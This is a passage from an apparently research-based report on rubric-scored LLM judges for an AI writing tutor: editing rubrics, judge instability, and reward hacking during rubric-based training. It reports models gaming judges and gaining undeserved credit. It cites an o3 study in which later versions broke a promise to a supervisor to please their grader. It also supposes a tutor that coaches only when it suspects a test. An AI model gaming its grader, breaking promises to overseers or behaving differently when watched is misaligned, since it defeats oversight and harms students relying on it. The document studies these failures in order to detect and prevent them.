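Suppose the school changes C2 to "does not write more than one sentence that the student could submit". The table shows what the judge should then do with five replies to the film student.

| Reply | Old C2 | New C2 |
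|---|---|---|
| Finished response | Fail | Fail |
| Polished paragraph with one sentence missing | Pass | Fail |
| One example sentence with an explanation | Pass | Pass |
| List of points in note form | Pass | Pass |
| Question about a scene in the film | Pass | Pass |

Only the verdict on the incomplete paragraph should change. The verdicts on C1, C3 and C4 should stay the same for all five replies, but a school can't assume they will if the judge marks all four criteria in one call. Replacing "more than one sentence" with "two or more sentences" shouldn't change any verdict.

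Some edits, such as the exemption for a student who dictates the response, are meant to affect only certain students. Fan and Yoon describe such cases by pairing each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age. They then label each criterion by whether it stays the same, changes its target or weight, or no longer applies. The tutor's rubric could include these labels for the student who dictates.

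| Criterion | Label | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| C1, purpose of the task | Stays the same | None |
| C2, no text ready to submit | Changes target | The tutor may write only what the student dictates |
| C3, a next step from the notes | Ceases to apply | The student has already composed the response |
| C4, tone | Changes weight, from 1 to 4 | The text has to keep the student's own voice |

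The labels also show what to test. For example, if the judge's verdicts on C1 change when the student dictates, the edit has had a side effect.

Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on responses not used to write the revision, and a separate review confirms that the original requirement still holds. In one of their examples, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location", because a judge had given credit to a reply that only mentioned regional differences.

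Clearer wording may not be enough if the judge isn't checking the response carefully. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and removed everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. To address this, they have the judge score separately whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether there is evidence to support it. The criterion then gets the lowest of the three scores.

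### Repairing a rubric without changing the judge

In PReMISE, Roy and colleagues studied how much a developer can achieve by editing only the rubric. They audited a rubric in four ways while keeping the judge's weights fixed.

| Part of the audit | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Structure | Whether each criterion covers one behaviour, is consistent, has a clear scope and gives concrete conditions that a judge can check |
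| Reliability | Whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether paraphrases give the same results |
| Preference fit | Whether the rubric applies to the prompts, measures several distinct qualities and helps a judge predict people's choices |
| Robustness | How often a response can get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion |

For the robustness check, one model writes 500 responses per criterion, each designed to score well without doing what the criterion is for. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A second model, which isn't given the scores, then checks each response that scored at least 7 for cheating. The "verified fool rate" is the share of all responses that score at least 7 and are found to be cheating.

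The team audited rubrics from six methods on four sets of human preferences, and no method was best at everything. They then tried two kinds of repair on their own rubrics. The first drops a criterion if the response people preferred doesn't usually score higher on it. The second rewrites criteria using a fixed set of seven operations, shown here with examples for a tutor.

| Operation | Example for a tutor |
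|---|---|
| State when the criterion applies | "Score C3 only if the student has shared notes" |
| List what earns no credit | "Do not reward general encouragement" |
| Cap the score after a serious fault | "At most 2 out of 5 if the reply contains a factual error about the film" |
| Split a criterion | Separate "is kind and useful" into two items |
| Replace an abstract term with something visible | Replace "fits the student's tone" with "avoids technical terms the student has not used" |
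| Describe a known trick | "A paragraph with one sentence missing still counts as finished text" |
| Stop other strengths from compensating | "If C2 fails, the total cannot exceed 2 out of 5" |

The team accepts a rewritten criterion only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing reliability too much. Each criterion is also limited to 150 words, so the team can't keep adding clauses to repair it.

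Dropping criteria raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human choices from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, averaged over three judges, two prompt formats and four datasets. But the judges did about as well with no rubric. In the five combinations of judge and format that allow a fair comparison, accuracy averaged 68.5 per cent with the repaired rubric and 68.7 per cent without a rubric. The repair seems to have removed criteria that made the judges less accurate, without giving them much new information about people's preferences.

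Rewriting criteria had a clearer benefit. It lowered the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, while agreement between judges hardly changed (from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the team allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the fool rate dropped to 29.9 per cent. These figures are approximate, because people disagreed with the checking model on 6 of the 22 responses it marked as cheating in a validation sample. Still, they are good evidence that editing the text can make an unchanged judge harder to fool.

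A school should be careful with the first kind of repair. Many students would prefer the finished film response to a coaching reply, so a procedure that drops criteria that conflict with users' preferences could drop C2. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics meant to override preferences.

Precise criteria can also make a judge easier to fool. Before any repairs, the team's detailed rubrics had a fool rate of 46.4 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent for a set of four broad criteria, including helpfulness and clarity. Roy and colleagues think this is because a precise criterion gives an attacker a definite target. The new C2 has this weakness, since a tutor could write the whole response by supplying one sentence per turn.

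### When rewording changes the verdict

Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change verdicts. Roy and colleagues took rubrics from six methods, wrote five paraphrases of each criterion, and checked whether DeepSeek-V3 produced similar results with each paraphrase. The average rank correlation between paraphrases was 0.70 for the most stable method's rubrics and 0.37 for the least stable. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking of results stayed the same.

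Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this more strictly. Their judges read a safety policy and records of AI agents at work, then labelled each record safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, using synonyms, or moving exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. They used a rewrite only if three people agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated.

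To allow for random variation, the team calculated

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt is repeated.

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change many verdicts. The table gives excess flips in percentage points and the other two columns as percentages.

| Judge | Excess flips, all rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient | Changes on repetition |
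|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 | 6.3 |

The judges clearly responded to the policy. When it became more lenient, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe. On every judge, a real change of policy had at least four times the effect of an average rewrite that kept the same meaning, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The figures do show that three of the four smaller judges changed a modest but significant share of verdicts for no good reason.

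The stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than when the same rubric was run again. The team still rates it "fragile" because 31 per cent of its changes were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. Since rewrites caused no extra changes overall, most of those changes were probably random. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls could remove much of that variation.

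All four smaller judges had significant excess flips even on clear cases, where strict and lenient human labels agreed. The excess was between 2.7 and 6.5 points. In one of these cases, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labelled the record unsafe every time under the original policy, then safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. The rewording seems to have corrected this verdict, so a flip is evidence that a judge is unstable but not that the new wording is worse.

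A judge that is stable with one rubric may not be stable with another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second one. A school therefore needs to test its judge on its own rubric.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues found that adding representative examples and context to rubrics for essay scoring and instruction following brought automatic raters closer to human ones, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement. For C2, a school might do better to add the incomplete paragraph as an example than to write several more clauses about it. Testing the edit on one kind of request isn't enough, because Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that edits can pass benchmark checks and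 still shift verdicts elsewhere.

### Versions, tests and permission

A rubric needs version control and regression testing, the software practices of keeping every version of a program and rerunning old tests after each change to check that nothing else has broken.

The version history should include the criteria, weights, aggregation rule, judge's prompt and exact judge model, with a hash of each version as in RULERS. It should also link each trained tutor to every rubric version used in its training. That list could be long with a method like Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric, which revised 45 per cent of 10,448 HealthBench criteria during training.

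The version number should stay out of the judge's prompt. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, to a policy, 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes may be random, but their direction suggests official-looking details made the judges stricter.

To test the new C2, a school could use five sets of replies:

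- incomplete paragraphs and similar cases, where the verdict should change
- clear passes and failures on C2, where it should stay the same
- replies that test C1, C3 and C4
- the same replies with a reworded C2
- replies from other subjects, such as programming and history.

The judge should also mark some replies several times with the same rubric, to measure random variation. Weng and colleagues estimated that 300 cases give a better than 85 per cent chance of detecting 5 points of excess flips. Teachers don't have to mark these replies, because the rewording test compares the judge with itself. They only have to confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing.

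Passing these tests shows only that the judge has changed. After the tutor is retrained, the school should give it new assignments and have teachers check its replies, including some for students who dictate. The school should repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the judge or students start making different kinds of requests.

These studies don't settle who should approve an edit. The developer could reasonably approve rewordings that pass the tests, while the school approves anything that changes what the tutor may do. The developer should not be able to approve a change of meaning alone, because it could loosen C2 to make its tutor score better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument implies that the people affected should also have a say, so the school should consult students who dictate before it writes their exemption.

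Somebody should also be responsible for reviewing the rubric regularly, even if nobody complains. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that AI systems can hold people to outdated values if their alignment doesn't adapt as norms change. Schools' views on how much a tutor may write could change within a few years, and a tutor trained on the old C2 would keep following it.

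## What happens when a model is trained to score well on the rubric?

When a developer retrains the tutor on the new C2, only the judge reads the criterion. The tutor gets the student's request and writes replies, and training adjusts it according to their scores. It therefore learns to do whatever raises the scores, which may differ from what the school meant by C2.

### One training step

Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step, the model writes several replies to the same request, often 16, and the judge scores them against the rubric. Each reply then gets an advantage:

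advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch of requests.

Suppose 15 of the tutor's 16 replies to the film student are vague, curt coaching. They pass C1 (purpose) and C2 (no text to submit) but fail C3 (next step) and C4 (tone), so they score 0.6. The last reply passes the other three criteria but includes a polished paragraph with one sentence missing, so it should fail the new C2 and also score 0.6. Every reply's advantage would then be zero. But if the judge wrongly passes the last reply on C2, it scores 1.0. Its advantage is then about 3.9, and every other reply's is about −0.26. A scoring error of 0.1 would produce the same advantages, because when all the other replies tie, dividing by the standard deviation cancels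 out the size of the error.

This mistake would hardly matter in a one-off evaluation. If 2 per cent of replies contain such a paragraph, the tutor's average score is too high by 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. But training makes such replies more common. With β at 0.1 in Zeng and colleagues' formula, an undeserved lead of 0.4 multiplies their odds by exp(4), or about 55, which raises their share from 2 to 53 per cent. If the judge instead wrongly fails a kind of reply, the tutor learns to produce it less often, so the error comes up less.

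The undeserved score in this example comes from the judge misapplying the rubric. The other possible source is a gap in the rubric itself. The tutor's rubric has no criterion for accuracy, so a judge that applied it perfectly could still give full marks to a warm coaching reply that misdescribes the film.

### Credit for things the model did not do

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two sources separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses against the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

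Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against GPT-4o-mini produced the same pattern in medicine.

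The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, its members scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement with those experts, compared with 74 to 76 for GPT-4o-mini. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics provide another check. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising during the decline, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen no reason to stop training.

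The team also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35 per cent, it credited something the response only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a response on the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the share of errors from each cause was similar for both judges and barely changed during training. The trained model seems to have exploited ordinary marking mistakes increasingly often, without finding new kinds. The tutor's C3 requires a next step that is both concrete and based on the student's notes, so a judge could wrongly give credit for a step that meets only one of those requirements.

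Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probability the model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the standard. In all four runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

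### When correct marking rewards a worse answer

A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model with the original on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubrics and the original when it didn't.

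The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 7, that the panel gave without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges still had a general standard, because their prompt named the five qualities and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The test therefore compares detailed rubrics with a general one that penalises padding, and it doesn't establish which answers doctors or patients would prefer. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. This may be mostly because it made more claims of every kind, but the reader still gets more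 misinformation. The damage was smaller on HealthBench conversations, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that check for correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. A rubric's author can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated, as they can the facts a good answer needs. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because the team didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

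Advice to see a clinician is sensible, but training on a rubric can turn it into boilerplate. One criterion rewards a response that "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action", which a stock sentence satisfies whatever the question. If some rubrics reward that sentence and none penalise it, adding it to every answer can only help the score. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that responses met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, the largest gain of any type, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Doctors give this advice selectively, and patients who read it after every answer can't tell when it is urgent. To keep the advice selective, a rubric also has to penalise it where it isn't needed.

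This kind of training therefore puts norms of restraint at a disadvantage. Criteria that forbid something were the only type the model met less often after training (53.0 per cent, down from 59.4). Each extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion that requires something to be present, but it may also break a prohibition, and the presence criteria carry far more weight.

The tutor's rubric is better protected than most because C2 has 40 per cent of the weight. Adding six desirable features worth 3 points each would weaken that protection by cutting C2's share to 14 per cent. Giving zero to any reply that fails C2 would prevent this, provided the judge's verdicts on C2 are right. Rewriting C2 as something the tutor must do, such as "asks the student to write the next sentence", would make things worse, because the tutor could write most of the response, ask for one more sentence and still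 pass.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows all the judge's biases, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the judge's score:

training score = clean score + α × b.

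One judge applies the rubric to produce the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The team defined the start of hacking as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed fixed thresholds.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on medical conversations, with one planted bias per run. The model exploited the bias in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of the feature appearing in responses that did the task well with the odds in those that didn't. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in the good responses.

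| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The model generally found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was also common in good work. This is likely because training on the task itself makes such features more common, so the model produces them often enough to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, though the pattern held when the team varied α. If it applies to tutoring, a judge's bias toward encouraging phrases would cause problems earlier than a bias toward self-praise, because good coaching replies often encourage the student.

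Exploiting a bias can leave a model worse than it was before training. Training without a planted bias raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

CHERRL covers only the judge's errors, so it doesn't address what the rubric leaves out. It can identify hacking but doesn't fix it. Because developers know when the hacking began, they can also use CHERRL to test monitoring tools. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs, without seeing the clean score. The best version came within 16 steps of the actual start in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Real biases may be harder to spot because they are often subtler than a fixed bonus and several can operate at once.

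### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make shortcuts less rewarding. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the score, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only on the steps that include that criterion. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

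Suppose each criterion has a probability f of being left out. On average, a response's lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which affects all responses equally. But the lead also varies from step to step, with variance

f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + … + wₖ²δₖ²),

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the difference between the response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. Consider a response that leads by 4 points. If δ is 1 throughout, the variance is four times as large when the lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points as when it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. Broad improvement therefore gives a steadier signal than a single trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

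Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked their responses to separate benchmarks. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
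| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It made little difference to the peaks, so it would help least where a developer can afford a stronger judge to show when to stop. Results for the smaller models were more mixed, though at least one setting beat the ordinary method in nearly every case. Hiding similar criteria together brought further gains, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion can keep rewarding the same trick.

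This remedy is meant to reduce undeserved credit from the judge. On science, it cut the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Sonnet rejected from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent. It can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

Rubric Dropout could also backfire on a short rubric with one vital prohibition. With four criteria and a minimum of three, it would hide C2 on about a quarter of the steps. On those steps, a friendly text that is ready to submit would score 1.0 and the curt coaching reply 0.83. C2 would still count on the other steps, but it seems unwise to reward the forbidden conduct at all. The school could ask the developer to show C2 on every step and hide only the other criteria, although nobody has tested this variation.

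### Telling excellent responses from good ones

A rubric can also be incomplete because it gives full marks too easily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why this matters most among the best responses. Suppose the original model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality, and the rubric's scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1 but may put the responses in a different order. Let q(u) be the true quality of a response with score u. After training with a drift penalty of strength β, the average quality is

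∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du.

The exponential gives high scores nearly all the influence. With β at 0.1, a perfect ranking produces an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst 40 per cent of responses leaves the average at 0.90, while reversing the best 40 per cent lowers it to 0.69. Training moves the model equally far from its starting point in each case, so the drop in quality comes entirely from moving in the wrong direction.

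The practical method follows from this result. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for a prompt, compares the two responses that score highest on it, and revises the rubric to capture the differences between them. It then repeats the process with the new top two. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one mentioned.

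Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. When trained on the initial rubrics, the model won 21.7 per cent of comparisons on medical prompts. This rose to 22.4 per cent when GPT-4.1 had refined the rubrics using one pair of good responses, 26.5 per cent with one pair of excellent responses, and 34.4 per cent with four pairs from a varied set of strong models. GPT-4.1 also picked the winners, so the rise in HealthBench scores from 30.0 to 35.1 per cent is more independent evidence. Refinement also let training run longer before it began to do harm.

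This remedy only partly addresses omissions from the rubric. In tests on pairs of high-quality responses, the share in which the rubric picked the better one rose from 40.3 per cent to between 47.9 and 49.2 per cent with four pairs, counting ties as failures. The added criteria may also bring back the problem with presence criteria. In the medical rubrics, the most common refinement was to require an explicit statement or justification (16.7 per cent), while only 6.6 per cent introduced penalties or prohibitions.

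Searching for bad responses that pass the rubric may work better for prohibitions. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a poor response that satisfies every criterion, another confirms the defect, and a third repairs the rubric. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to a response that also places Paris in Asia. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. The method also targets omissions and vague wording. For the tutor, the first model might write a complete film response labelled "just an example", which would show the school that C2 needs to cover examples.

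### Does the model learn the role or its examiner?

An AI tutor might coach students because that is what tutors do, or because its grader rewards coaching. As long as the grader rewards coaching, both kinds of tutor write the same replies and get the same scores, so training can't favour the first over the second.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders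 who want honesty. For the other, these preferences were swapped.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The team also planted beliefs about harmless coding style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or company leaders. Their choices between users and leaders changed little, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

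This is strong evidence that one model followed its grader more closely as training went on. It is weaker evidence about a tutor, because the study covers a single run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents described a program that grades code rather than a judge using a role's rubric.

The studies of rubric training show that a model can pick up habits its judge overvalues, such as padding medical answers, but they don't show a model deliberately following a grader. A model can learn these habits without learning that a judge exists. The habits would appear in every conversation, so teachers could find them by reading a sample of replies. A tutor that worked out what its grader rewards would be harder to catch, because it might coach students when it suspected a test and write their film responses for them when it didn't.

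It is hard to predict which of these a role-trained model would become. If developers train one assistant on rubrics for tutors, copy editors and clinicians, it scores better when it infers which standard applies to each request. Making that inference is part of understanding roles, but it is also practice at guessing what an examiner wants. Frequent edits to the rubrics might strengthen the habit of guessing, since a model that can guess the current standard does well under every version. A short period of training on one stable rubric, however, may only make coaching more common.

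Developers could test this by adapting the o3 experiment. They would train one copy of the tutor on documents saying that the judge rewards finished texts and teachers want coaching, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If both copies did what the judge rewards, the tutor would have learned to satisfy the judge. If both did what teachers want, it would be following the people in charge, which is closer to the goal but still not the same as learning the role. A tutor that had learned the role should coach in both cases, because the documents change only what the judge rewards and what teachers want, not what tutoring is for. The developers would also have to check that the tutor had absorbed the documents, since Højmark and colleagues found that models didn't always recall planted facts while working on a task.

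## When does a reward model with the norm in its weights do better?

A developer who doubts that any rubric can describe good tutoring can instead fit a scalar reward model to experienced tutors' choices between pairs of replies, so nobody has to write the standard down. This should work better than a rubric when tutors reliably recognise a good reply but can't say what makes it good.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

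Suppose two coaching replies to the film student both pass C1 to C4. One asks which scene annoyed the student, and the other asks for the film's main theme. An experienced tutor may see at once that the first question will get this student talking. If asked why, the tutor might say that the question is more personal. But being personal is a poor criterion, because a personal question can also embarrass a student or lead away from the film.

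A rubric contains only what its writers managed to state. When a case falls outside the rubric, the judge relies on tendencies it learned in training, which may differ from a tutor's. A model fitted to tutors' choices can learn any pattern in them, including patterns nobody has named. So if tutors choose consistently, and their stated criteria explain only part of their choices, the fitted model should predict the rest better than the judge does.

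Spangher and colleagues' results fit this argument, because even 144 written criteria predicted story ratings less well than training on examples did. Similarly, *JudgeProfile* found that, for three of the four judges it studied, fine-tuning on all the preference data worked better than adjusting the weights of explicit attributes.

The closest evidence on a professional role comes from *MathTutorBench* (2025), which tested whether models score expert teachers' replies above those of novices. A reward model fine-tuned on tutoring preferences was right 84 per cent of the time, more often than prompted judges, including one with an extended prompt. General reward models were barely better than guessing. However, a model can score well on this test by recognising who wrote a reply, so the fine-tuned model may have learned partly how experts write and not only how they teach.

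A judge may also keep its usual preferences after being given a criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models explicit criteria and found them clearly less accurate when the criterion favoured the response that most people liked less. A tutor's rubric often favours the less popular response, because many students would rather be given the finished text.

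However, an expert's failure to explain a skill doesn't prove that nobody can explain it, so some skills that look tacit may just not have been written down yet. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared guidance that a language model wrote after reading novice and expert replies with a framework drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and concluded that the model explained the skill better. Other methods also turn examples into text. *CDRRM* generates rubrics by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, and *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and searches for rubric wording that makes the judge's verdicts match known outcomes.

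### A reward model for playing characters

The most striking result for learned norms comes from role play, where a chatbot speaks as a character such as Harry Potter. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark covering seven capabilities: developing the story, changing scenes, staying in character, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness (holding the user's interest). Each item contains two conversations that share a character profile and history but end with different replies.

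Three annotators compared each pair. The team kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of 1,000 sampled candidate pairs, 172 survived all the filtering. This filtering makes the labels dependable but removes the conflicts between criteria that cause judges so much trouble.

To train their reward model, RoleRM, the team had annotators rank five candidate replies from best to worst. A full ranking of five yields ten pairs. Training on only the four pairs of adjacent replies did not converge, probably because the replies were too similar. The final training set had about 205,000 human-labelled pairs from 35,000 conversations, plus public preference data. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

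| Model | Average | Story | Staying in character | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM (8 billion parameters) | 88.3 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, best open general reward model | 70.6 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 61.0 |

The percentages imply that the benchmark has about 430 pairs, with 50 to 71 per capability. RoleRM's average lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the figures for single capabilities are rough. Its lead over GPT-4o was largest on story (24 points) and smallest on safety (13 points). This roughly fits the tacit-knowledge argument, since rules for safety are easier to write down than rules for good storytelling.

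### Did the judges get the standard?

GPT-4o and the other prompted judges received only the names of the standard's seven capabilities, such as "character consistency" and "dialogue attractiveness", listed in one sentence of the prompt without definitions. They then had to pick an overall winner or give a single score.

Ding and colleagues had written fuller text, with a definition of each capability and guidelines for ranking the training replies. The guidelines listed eight faults that mark the worst reply and five strengths that mark the best, and they penalised wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. The annotators ranked replies by the same seven capabilities that the benchmark tests, so RoleRM learned from thousands of judgments that applied the benchmark's own standard. Its training data and the benchmark also drew partly on the same collections of dialogues, although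 the two sets didn't overlap.

The comparison therefore shows that a model trained on a standard beats judges that see only the standard's headings. The team didn't test a judge with the full guidelines, so the comparison doesn't show that training on a standard works better than giving it to a judge as a rubric. Such a judge might close much of the gap. In RubricBench, replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points, more than RoleRM's 19-point lead over GPT-4o. The judges in the RoleRM comparison are also old by now.

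### Why a tutor is not a character

Role-play is mostly about the user's experience. A convincing villain may lie and bully, and the people who enjoy the story can judge whether the villain is played well. Ding and colleagues therefore told annotators to rank by subjective impression.

A tutor has duties that the student may not welcome, and teachers and schools have a legitimate say in how it behaves. The finished film response would score well on following instructions and perhaps on attractiveness. A tutor must also be able to justify a refusal, whereas no one has to justify a villain's menace to a reader. So RoleRM's success is fair evidence about C4, the tutor's tone, but weak evidence about C2, the rule against text ready to submit.

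Role play also shows how much data a new role might need. In *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 4,873 pairs of replies on whether they fitted a character's background and 4,600 on how attractive they were. The resulting reward models agreed with people about 74 per cent of the time on characters from the training data, but only 64 and 63 per cent of the time on new characters. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training reached only 51 and 52 per cent on new characters, which is close to guessing.

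Fang and colleagues reduced the need for labels by letting the reward model add unlabelled pairs to its training data when it was confident about them. With 2,250 labelled pairs per quality to start, four rounds raised average accuracy from 58.8 to 62.1 per cent, slightly above the 61.3 per cent they got from 4,800 labelled pairs alone. With the larger starting set, the gains had disappeared by the fourth round, possibly because the model was training on its own mistakes.

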